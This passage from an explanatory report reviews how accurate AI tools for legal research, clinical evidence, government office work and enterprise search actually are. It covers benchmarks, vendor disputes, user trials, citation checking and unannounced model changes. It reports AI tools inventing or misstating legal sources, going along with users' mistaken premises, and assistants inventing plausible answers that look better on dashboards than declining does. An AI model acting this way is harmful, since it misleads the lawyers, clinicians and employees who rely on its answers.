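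Westlaw's tool more often misstated the sources it retrieved. One answer said the Supreme Court had established a rule in Robers v. United States when the Court had decided the opposite. Other answers repeated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after generating the text and omits any case that Westlaw has flagged as overruled. That would leave claims based on overruled cases, which are especially likely to be false, without a citation for the reader to check.

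Each product lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer and infer what had gone wrong.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong place or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
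| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The figures are shares of each product's hallucinated answers, and a single hallucination can have several causes. They suggest that LexisNexis had most to gain from better search, and Thomson Reuters from a model that interprets cases more accurately. The figures are inferences, however, because the researchers couldn't see which passages had reached the model. The Lexis+ AI column is also based on only about 34 answers.

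### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the "nearly zero" remark, made on LawNext's own podcast, concerned the Westlaw tool, which the researchers hadn't tested. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters said Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for research into cases and statutes, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The researchers answered that the company had refused them access to that tool three times.

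Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the tool it had recommended, which produced about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also about twice as many hallucinations.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests on hundreds of real research questions showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found a higher error rate because it included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask, and he pointed out that the product's homepage has a warning about occasional inaccuracies.

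The difference between 42% and 90% is hard to explain by the choice of questions alone. The study's strangest questions, those with false premises, had the highest accuracy across the tools. Hallucination rates were slightly higher for questions about particular places and times, but they were also high for general research, which is what the products are for. Looser grading could account for much of the remaining difference, but even if Thomson Reuters counted every incomplete answer as accurate, the study's figure would rise only to 67%. Dahn's post doesn't define accuracy or include any test questions, so outsiders can't check the 90%.

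LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data showed a much lower rate of hallucination, and that a new version of the product, released in late April 2024, dealt with many of the problems. The company's defence of its advertising depends on a narrow meaning of "hallucination". LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three Times the Rate of Thomson Reuters Product* promises "not perfection" but links that lead to real documents. By that standard, the answer about Arturo D. contains no hallucination. As the title suggests, the company also used the study to advertise. A year later LexisNexis (2025) advised lawyers to verify every linked citation before using it, which is sound advice, but the checking uses up some of the time the tool saves.

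### Vals AI's tests against lawyers

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has published two reports that look far more favourable. Vendors agreed to take part in both, and lawyers working without generative AI did the same tasks as the products.

In February 2025 Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* compared CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, Vincent AI from vLex, Harvey's assistant, and Oliver from the smaller company Vecflow on seven legal tasks. Large law firms supplied the tasks and broke each approved answer into elements. An LLM judge marked each element as present or missing, and for most tasks the score is the share present. The lawyers in the comparison group received the work as if from an ordinary client and didn't know it was a test.

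| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey | Oliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| Summarising | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | – | 64.8% | 77.8% | – |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 78.0% | – | 80.2% | 66.9% |
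| Amending contracts | 79.7% | – | 53.6% | 65.0% | – |
| Researching company filings | 70.1% | – | – | – | 55.2% |

Some of the wins over the lawyers are small, such as Oliver's 57 to 54 on the 77 elements in the document questions. Vals reports a margin of 5.2 points on the lawyers' score, but that is one standard error, and the usual 95% margin is about twice as wide. Harvey's lead of 19 elements is too large to dismiss.

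This scoring also favors long answers. An answer earns credit for each expected element and loses nothing for an extra false statement unless one of the elements covers it. The lawyers wrote short answers and lost marks for omissions. For example, when asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach, they correctly answered yes but left out the period allowed for fixing the breach, which all the products included.

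For most of these tasks the tester supplied the documents, so the results measure how well the products read documents rather than how well they find them. The clearest exception was research in EDGAR, the US government's database of company filings, where the only product with a published score did worse than the lawyers.

Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report tested legal research by putting about 200 questions from law firms to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from, with at least two people marking each one. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

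| | Lawyers | Specialist products | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 78% to 81% | 80% |
| Quality of sources | – | 76% on average | 70% |
| Overall score | 69% | 74% to 78% for all four products | |

The lawyers' accuracy and the source scores come from LawNext, which also reported that lawyers took about 23 minutes per question. The products' scores were too close together to rank them with much confidence. Specialist databases seem to have helped with citations more than with accuracy. The products other than ChatGPT did markedly worse on the 14 questions about more than one jurisdiction. On the only question that covered all 50 states, Counsel Stack timed out and Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source.

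### The right to withdraw

Vals lets any vendor withdraw a product before publication. LexisNexis withdrew in February, after the report was written. It told Artificial Lawyer, in *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, that a product upgrade had made the results out of date. Harvey withdrew from the EDGAR task, and vLex from the chronology task.

None of the three largest research platforms appears in the October results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't enter, according to LawNext. vLex entered and then withdrew, saying that the test wasn't designed for enterprise AI tools. Vendors with poor scores have more reason to withdraw, so the published averages are probably higher than a compulsory test would have produced, though the withheld scores may have been good. At least one of the participants is also a Vals customer.

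The vendors that remain can use the scores in their marketing. Thomson Reuters presents the February results to buyers in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*. But it did not enter the October test of legal research, the task on which Magesh and colleagues had found that its Westlaw tool hallucinated most often of the three legal tools.

### How 80% accuracy can go with 40% hallucination

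Much of the apparent contradiction between the Stanford and Vals results could come from the scoring. In the October report, an answer earns 3 points for accuracy if it is correct, 2 if it reaches the right conclusion with a minor error, 1 if its errors are serious enough to cast doubt on it, and 0 if it is wrong. Magesh and colleagues gave no partial credit and counted any answer with a false statement as a hallucination. Here is how 100 hypothetical answers would score under both systems.

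| Answers | Points each (Vals AI) | Hallucination (Magesh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with no errors | 3 | No |
| 25 right, with a minor false statement | 2 | Yes |
| 10 right, with a serious false statement | 1 | Yes |
| 5 wrong | 0 | Yes |

Vals's accuracy score is the points earned divided by the 300 available:

accuracy = (60 × 3 + 25 × 2 + 10 × 1) / 300 = 80%

The hallucination rate for the same answers is 40%. The 80% matters more to a lawyer who wants a good first draft, while the 40% matters more to one who plans to copy the answer into a court filing. Vals also marked answers down for omissions, which Magesh and colleagues did not, so its scoring is stricter on some questions.

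The tests also differ in their questions. Vals told the products which body of law to search, something real users may not do, and took its questions from everyday practice, while the Stanford team chose a difficult mix. No product has a published result in both tests. The products Vals tested were a year newer, so some of the improvement may be real, but comparing the two studies can't show how much. The Stanford team didn't test any lawyers, so nobody knows how often a person would have made a false statement in answer to the same questions.

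### Fifty-state surveys in 2026

Both big vendors advertise tools that compare the law of all 50 states in minutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested this task with 1,647 yes-or-no questions on unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

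| System | Accuracy | Share of true provisions found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Best ordinary RAG system in an earlier study | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA, a research tool | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the relevant states. A lawyer could weed out the wrong entries from Westlaw's tool, though it would be tedious. The omissions would be harder to catch, because the list from Lexis+ AI would be short and fairly accurate, with no sign that it was incomplete.

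Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, compared with 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to leave out background that they gave the other systems. This may have lowered Westlaw's score, but paying customers face the same limit.

The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI 24 of the questions in two ways, first as part of a survey of all states and then for three states at a time. Twelve answers changed. Eight of the changes corrected a mistake and four introduced one, so accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw's tool always answered "yes" both ways, and was wrong on seven questions.

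The comparison with STARA needs more caution because some of the paper's authors helped build it. They checked its 181 apparent false alarms and found that 135 were real provisions that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting for these omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not rescore the commercial products, but they checked samples of those products' apparent false alarms on three question types and found that 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw were real provisions.

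A full correction wouldn't necessarily help the commercial products. Each of the 135 changes turns a "no" in the approved answers into a "yes", so a tool like Lexis+ AI, which usually answers "no", could lose more points than it gained. The corrections also favour STARA, because the researchers looked mainly for omissions that STARA had found. STARA is more accurate, but it needs roughly 3.3 hours of processing to put one question to all 50 states, or 50 minutes if four tasks run at once.

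These results are newer than the 2024 Stanford study, but they cover one narrow task. For general legal research, the Stanford study's range is still in use. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from October, cites 17% to 33% as the rate for commercial tools. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that both vendors have released new assistants since the Stanford study, Protégé in January 2025 and CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which surveys the research, concludes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that existing evaluations measure different tasks.

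*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters's own benchmark of CoCounsel Legal, in which experienced attorneys reviewed the product's work on 50 complex tasks. Longer tasks may well be closer to what lawyers do, but a vendor that chooses the tasks also decides what counts as doing well, as Alexander partly acknowledges. The sample is also small. By the 3/n rule, even a result of no errors on 50 tasks would be consistent with an error rate of up to 6%.

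### A small test in medicine

OpenEvidence is an assistant that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Its chief executive prefers to call it a search engine because it provides sources for every query, according to Martyniuk and McNeil's *OpenEvidence* (2026). In *Promise or Precaution*, a study published in October 2026, 11 clinicians in six countries, including the United States, Kenya and Taiwan, looked up ten common conditions and rated the results.

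| Quality | Share of the 80 ratings that were favourable |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 88% |
| Argument and evidence | 75% |
| Comprehensiveness | 73% |

The favourable accuracy ratings include answers that were "almost entirely" accurate, some of which Magesh and colleagues would have counted as hallucinations. The 88% figure is based on 80 ratings of only ten conditions, so its margin of error is at least 7 points either way. The researchers also rated the answers themselves. The result is reasonable evidence that the tool handles common conditions well, but weak evidence about rare ones, where a doctor is more likely to need it.

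The comparison between countries may be more useful to buyers. Results for clinicians in the United States matched management guidelines better and were perceived as more valuable. An American test result may therefore not apply to a hospital in Nairobi, even though the product is the same.

### What outside testers can't see

Magesh and colleagues stopped at 202 questions because LexisNexis's terms of use prohibit automated queries and because grading the answers was laborious. The newer legal products were even harder to get access to. Large law firms can run their own trials. Paul Weiss tested Harvey but published no figures, so smaller firms learned little from the trial.

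Outsiders also don't know which version they are testing. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their study and couldn't tell whether LexisNexis had changed its own software or the underlying model had changed. They kept half of their questions private because answers to published questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate later test scores, but vendors still see every question testers enter.

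The vendor also holds the logs of what customers ask and how often. Without them, an outside tester can't turn the error rate on a chosen list of questions into a rate for ordinary use. Magesh and colleagues instead tested whether retrieval had ended hallucinations, as the advertising implied, and 202 questions were enough to show that it hadn't.

Legal research products are unusually easy for outsiders to test because every Westlaw or Lexis customer searches largely the same collection. If Lexis+ AI relies on an overruled case for a researcher at Stanford, it can do the same for a law firm in Ohio. An assistant that searches a company's own files has a different collection at every customer. A tester could run thousands of questions through the product Niamh's employer uses, with well-kept sample documents, and report excellent results, but Niamh would still get the answer "16 weeks" from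 a handbook the tester never saw.

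## Trials with employees who use the tools

LexisNexis advises lawyers to verify every linked citation, and many of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied rely on people to check their systems' output. Both practices assume that users will catch the mistakes. If they did, an assistant that is wrong 17% of the time could still be safe. Researchers test this assumption by having people do tasks with and without a tool and grading their work.

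### Law students with a RAG product

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a legal RAG product. In October 2024, 127 law students in Minnesota and Michigan each did six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as writing a legal memo, a client email and a non-disclosure agreement. They did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI, which draws on vLex's legal sources, and two with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers assigned the tools at random, and the graders didn't know who had used which.

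The table combines figures from LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in overall quality, on four of six tasks | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Cut in working time, on five of six tasks | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
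| Hallucinations in the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The gains in quality came mostly from clearer, better organised writing. Neither tool consistently improved accuracy, and Vincent AI lowered it on one task. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement.

The hallucination counts are too small to rank the tools. Each column covers at most 254 pieces of work, two from each of 127 students. If students without AI and students with o1-preview had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 11 would happen about 12% of the time. The counts also cover only finished work, so they can't separate errors the students caught from errors the tool never made.

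The version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* published by the Centre for the Governance of AI reports productivity gains of up to 115% for Vincent AI and 140% for o1-preview. The paper's other results imply smaller gains. If work is 15% better and takes 37% less time, productivity rises by a factor of 1.15 / 0.63, a gain of about 83%. The higher figures may come from averaging each student's own ratio, which lets a few very fast students raise the average.

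The students also misjudged the tools. They thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent AI better for quality, but o1-preview produced the larger gains in quality and Vincent AI produced the largest cut in time.

A newer trial by four Minnesota law professors, including Schwarcz, used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that about 100 students took part, and that those given AI to summarise a set of legal materials did 50% to 70% better on that task. They also did better on the next tasks, which everyone did without AI. Finally, all the students used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

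The professors suggest that the AI replaced careful thinking in the strong drafts. That is possible, but grading is noisy, and some of the top-scoring drafts got higher marks than they deserved by chance. Those would tend to score lower on a second marking even if nobody had changed a word. Every student revised with AI, so there was no comparison group without it.

### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents. Their company gradually introduced an assistant based on a GPT-3 model, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

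This is stronger evidence about ordinary work than a classroom trial, because the agents dealt with real customers. But issues resolved per hour is a weak measure of correctness. A customer who gets the wrong refund deadline may thank the agent and leave, and the company will count the issue as resolved.

### Reported and measured savings in the UK government

The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave 20,000 employees Copilot licences. Its most often quoted result, a saving of 26 minutes a day, came from users' own estimates, and there was no comparison group.

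The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and a comparison group of 2,535 without it. After adjusting for differences such as grade, job and interest in AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. However, the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and all the outcomes were self-reported. The adjustment can't rule out the possibility that keen users overestimated the benefits.

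*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) collected 300 diaries in which staff recorded each use of Copilot and estimated how long the task would have taken without it. The evaluators then watched and timed 11 people doing set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and a colleague scored the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Saving measured | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
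|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 12 minutes | 13 seconds | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 36 minutes | 4 minutes slower | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making slides | None | 8 minutes | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The diary figures are already cautious because the evaluators counted the time spent on a task as lost if someone didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was there. For data analysis, this cut the average saving from 2 hours to 0.6 hours.

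The table hardly supports the department's conclusion that the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias had little effect, because the diary results conflict with the timed results for Excel and slides. With only two or three people in each group, though, one person who is good at spreadsheets could account for the Excel result. The slide result is more worrying, because Copilot users finished the slides in a little over half the time but got them badly wrong.

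The department's usage data also make the 26 minutes look high. Staff there averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, so each action would have had to save about 23 minutes. Other departments may have used it more.

### What gains in speed and satisfaction miss

In the same pilot, 72% of respondents were satisfied with Copilot and less than 1% were dissatisfied. 22% said they had noticed false or misleading information, and 43% said they had not. The 43% includes people who received no false statements and people who received them and believed them, and satisfaction ratings can't distinguish the two groups. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, describes a car-shopping experiment in which people preferred searching with an LLM even when their decisions were less accurate.

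Measuring rare errors also takes a much larger trial than measuring speed, because every task has a completion time but few contain a serious mistake. Researchers would have to grade about 2,300 pieces of work in each group to have the customary 80% chance of telling an error rate of 1% from one of 2%. Schwarcz and colleagues had at most 254.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a way to weigh the two together:

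break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix on average. At the Department for Work and Pensions, where the saving was 19 minutes a day, one extra mistake that takes 40 hours to fix would cancel the savings from 126 working days, or about six months. A satisfaction survey halfway through would probably not detect it.

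Checking every answer removes much of the speed gain. Lijo compares two speed figures for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that its models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. In the GDPval paper, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures.

Averages can also hide which tasks a tool helps with. Lijo reanalysed a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. The programmers did each of the 246 tasks only once, either with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

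### How often people look at the source

Niamh could catch the 16-week error by opening the linked handbook and noticing that it dates from 2022. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how often people make similar checks. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten of their own questions on a website that returned answers from GPT-4. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. For some of them, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions.

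Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. More than half of those who saw citations never checked any. The 9.8% figure overstates how much they verified, because a check meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, which is quicker than reading the page. But participants had nothing at stake, and an employee about to book leave may well take more care.

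People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers no higher than answers with none (7.55 out of 10 against 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance). So an irrelevant link seems to raise trust mainly among people who don't check it. An outdated handbook is harder to spot than an irrelevant source, since its file name would look right.

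Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. This appears to conflict with Ding and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible because Ding and colleagues measured how much people trusted an answer, whether or not it was right, while the other experiment measured what people did with wrong answers. Sources can raise trust in general and still help the few people who read them.

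Explanations are riskier. In the experiment that Blanchard and colleagues cite, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and people asked fewer follow-up questions. Expertise may not protect users. *VArify* (2026) cites work in which knowledge graph specialists trusted wrong LLM answers too much when the answers came with a helpful-looking diagram.

General warnings do little. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three kinds of task. Niamh's employer could replace "AI can make mistakes" with a line such as "Answers about leave may come from an old handbook; check the date."

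Keeping people reading the source also helps. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on. AI highlighting of text in the complaints cut working time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries made no difference.

### When the pair does worse than one of its members

Adding a person to a tool doesn't always reduce errors, because people also change right answers into wrong ones. Let q be the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, s the share of those that the person catches and corrects, and f the share of right answers that the person spoils. Then:

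error rate of the pair = q × (1 − s) + (1 − q) × f

As tools improve, a careless reviewer becomes more likely to do harm. If a reviewer corrects 40% of a tool's wrong answers but makes 3% of its right answers wrong, the review would lower a 20% error rate to 14.4% but raise a 5% error rate to 5.85%.

Blanchard and colleagues report a medical study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a condition and decide what to do about it. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used whatever they normally would.

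In a trial at Boston Consulting Group, researchers gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the model handled badly. Consultants with the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. On tasks the model handled well, it made consultants 25% faster. A company's own result therefore depends on how many of its tasks look suitable for the model but aren't, which the trial wasn't designed to estimate.

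One remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), such measures reduce overreliance without making people better at choosing when to rely on the tool. In the formula, they raise both s and f.

### Why checking fades

People in a trial have usually just had training and know that their work will be graded, so they have reminders to check the tool's answers. An employee who has used an assistant for eight months has neither reminder and remembers mostly good answers.

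That memory is misleading. Suppose Niamh's assistant gives a wrong answer to 5 questions in 100, and she checks one answer in ten, about the rate that Ding and colleagues found. If she is equally likely to check right and wrong answers, she finds an average of one error per 200 answers. After 100 answers, there is a 61% chance that she has found none. If she assumes the unchecked answers are right, the assistant's error rate will seem to be about a tenth of what it is, which gives her a reason to check less.

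Lijo works out what this costs. In the model, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average if there is one, fixing it takes 10, and an error that slips through costs 600 minutes later. The longer someone has already checked, the less the next minute is likely to find. The best moment to stop comes when another minute of checking saves less than a minute of later trouble, and at that point the share of documents still containing an error is:

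5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

As the tool improves, employees check its output less, and the share of errors that get through stays the same until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, the best amount of checking is about 12 minutes per document. Someone who believes the rate is 1% will check for less than a minute, and 8.5% of documents will go out with an error. This appears to save 12 minutes per document, but with later repairs included, each document takes 33 minutes longer on average than it would have with proper checking.

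Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafting model's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none under the true rate. The reviewer was a language model following costs set out in its prompt, so the result confirms the prediction's logic more than it shows how people behave.

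There is little direct evidence on whether employees check AI output less over time. The Department for Business and Trade couldn't assess long-term effects. Its interviews found that staff tended to use Copilot more as the pilot went on, and that some didn't check every output, especially if they weren't going to share it. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions said they consistently reviewed what Copilot wrote, but nobody observed whether they did. None of these trials tracked how much people checked from month to month.

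A company that wants to stop checking can work out how much evidence it needs. With Lijo's costs, checking costs more than it saves once the error rate is below 0.85%. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 350 consecutive documents, all carefully checked and free of errors. If the supplier then changes the model, the company has to start the count again.

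## What companies can observe in live use

Once an assistant is in use, the company no longer has to invent test questions because its staff ask real ones. These have no approved answers to check replies against. The company can see what someone asked, what the assistant replied and what the person did next, and has to infer from these whether the reply was right.

### What each signal misses

Users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. If the answer doesn't help, they may rephrase the question or contact a person, which support teams call an escalation. The company can also have experts grade a sample of past answers, or it can run an A/B test of two versions. The table shows each signal in the case where Niamh reads "16 weeks" with a link to the 2022 handbook.

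| Signal | What it picks up | After Niamh's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Answers that look unhelpful | A thumbs up, or nothing |
| Rephrased question | Answers that missed the point | Nothing, because she got a figure |
| Escalation | Answers that left someone stuck | Nothing until she applies for leave |
| Expert grading | Errors the expert recognises | An error, if the sample includes her question and the expert knows the 2026 policy |
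| A/B test | Differences between two versions | Nothing, if both versions find the old handbook |

Users react more visibly when an assistant declines to answer than when it invents an answer. Suppose 100 questions a month have no answer in the company's files. If the assistant declines all of them, 60 users might contact HR and another 20 might rephrase their question. If it invents a plausible figure each time, hardly any users would do either, so it would look much better on a dashboard that counts escalations and repeated questions. A team that adjusts its prompts to lower those counts may end up with an assistant that rarely declines, even when the files contain no answer.

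Some errors do become visible, but late and outside the assistant's own records. Niamh is four months into the job and entitled to 10 weeks. If she applies for 16, HR will turn down six of them, perhaps months after the conversation, and will record the refusal in its own system with no link to the assistant. The insurance team that Pan and colleagues interviewed faced a similar delay. A colleague with five years' service who reads "16 weeks" and takes 16 loses four weeks of leave, and probably nobody ever finds out.

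Expert grading is the only one of these signals that directly measures correctness, but it covers few answers. If the assistant gives 4,000 answers a month and experts grade 100 of them, each answer has a 2.5% chance of being graded. Even if the experts find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. A/B tests are the best way to find out whether a new version caused an improvement, because they assign users to versions at random. But they still need an outcome to measure, and if that outcome is thumbs-up ratings, a version that makes things up may score higher.

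### A pilot and a live system at Bloomberg

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bloomberg, the financial data company, used live questions to find a fault, fix it and watch the result. In a one-month pilot, 55 staff in roles such as support, operations and compliance asked an ordinary RAG assistant roughly 4,000 questions. They liked its fluent answers but had trouble with its citations. Some links led to pages that weren't among the retrieved documents. Others led to real documents that didn't contain the text they were supposed to support, which the paper calls citation drift. Even in the right document, the relevant lines could be hard to find if the page was long. These problems occurred even though the prompt told the model to use only the supplied documents and cite their addresses.

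The fix puts a mechanical check between two model calls. The first call copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents, each with its address. Ordinary software then takes every run of five consecutive words in a passage and looks for it in the cited document:

overlap = five-word runs found in the document / five-word runs in the passage

If the overlap is above 70%, the software keeps the passage. If it is lower but not zero, the software trims the passage to the matching part. If it is zero, the software checks the other retrieved documents, corrects the link if one matches, and otherwise discards the passage. The second call writes the answer from the remaining text, and the interface highlights the source text behind each citation.

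The sentence "The Dublin office gives 16 weeks of parental leave" has nine words and therefore five runs of five words. If the model miscopied 16 as 20, all five runs would contain the error, so the overlap would be zero and the sentence would be removed. In a 40-word passage, one wrong figure affects only 5 of the 36 runs, so the overlap is 86% and the passage is kept. Under this rule, a single wrong word can remain in any passage of 21 words or more. This is a minor weakness because current models rarely miscopy. A bigger one is that text copied correctly from the 2022 handbook scores 100%.

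Kabra and colleagues tested the method on about 500 questions from the pilot, using two open models. They compared it with prompting the models to include citations (direct prompting) and with prompting them to put a citation after every sentence.

| Method | Invalid links, Llama 3.1 8B | Invalid links, Llama 3.3 70B | Cites an approved document, 8B | Cites an approved document, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
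| Direct prompting | 31% | 18% | 52% | 73% |
| Citation after every sentence | 54% | 23% | 47% | 71% |
| EvidenT | 0% | 0% | 77% | 93% |

The first two columns give the share of answers with at least one link to a page the search hadn't returned. The zeros are largely a result of the design, since the second call receives only links that the software has checked. By the 3/n rule, zero cases in 500 answers are also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. Requiring more citations made the small model invent more.

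The last two columns are harder to interpret because an answer passes if it links to even one approved document, whether or not the answer is true. The experts also didn't try to list every suitable document, so an answer fails if the only document it cites is suitable but not on the list. The paper's headline improvement of 29% is consistent with the larger model's results, since 93 is 27% more than 73 and 31% more than 71. The smaller model started lower and gained more.

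The software found citation drift (a wrong link) in 24% of cases with the small model and 13.5% with the large one. The check added about two seconds to a ten-second answer and, with the large model, discarded 9% of the extracted passages. In the large model's answers, 98% of ten-word sequences also appeared in the cited documents, compared with 32% under direct prompting. This overlap makes answers easy to verify, but the method suits looking things up better than combining several sources, and Kabra and colleagues don't recommend it for answers that need much paraphrase.

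The company then ran the system for five months with more than 200 users. The share of helpful ratings rose 28% relative to the baseline RAG system, ratings of relevance rose 19%, and 90% of users kept using it. Kabra and colleagues do not claim that the system caused these gains, because search quality, the interface, the mix of users and how people had fitted the tool into their work all affect live ratings. They did not randomly assign a group to stay on the old system, and they leave an A/B test to future work.

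The caution seems justified. The live system served a larger and more scattered group than the pilot did. People may also rate it higher for the convenience of highlighted sources, whether or not the answers are better. If the 10% who stopped using it were the least satisfied, the average rating would rise with no change in quality. The 28% is relative, and the paper doesn't give the starting point, so it could mean a rise from 50% to 64% or from 70% to about 90%. The laboratory result on links is solid, but the live figures, though encouraging, can't show how much the fix contributed.

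### When the model changes behind the interface

A running system can change even when the company does nothing. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that providers announce when they retire a model but may not announce small updates. In its example, a travel assistant lists non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, but sometimes fails to after an unannounced update. No error message appears and replies are just as fast, so monitoring only error messages and response times would miss the change. The paper recommends running a fixed set of test questions continuously instead of only before a release. If the company changes its prompt and model at the same time, it should also test each change separately to know which one to undo.

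*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of how a model's behavior changes between versions. GPT-4 told prime numbers from composite ones with 84% accuracy in its March 2023 version and 51%, close to chance, in its June version. GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. GPT-4 did worse partly because it had become less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. Since the two versions were openly different, the result is better evidence of how much a routine upgrade can alter than of secret changes, which people often cite it to prove.

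In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes in LLM services, some of which return the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model), asked for one token back and recorded those probabilities. Because the probabilities vary from hour to hour, the software compared each day's average with the previous day's and reported a change only when the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual variation. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

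| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven companies serving open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
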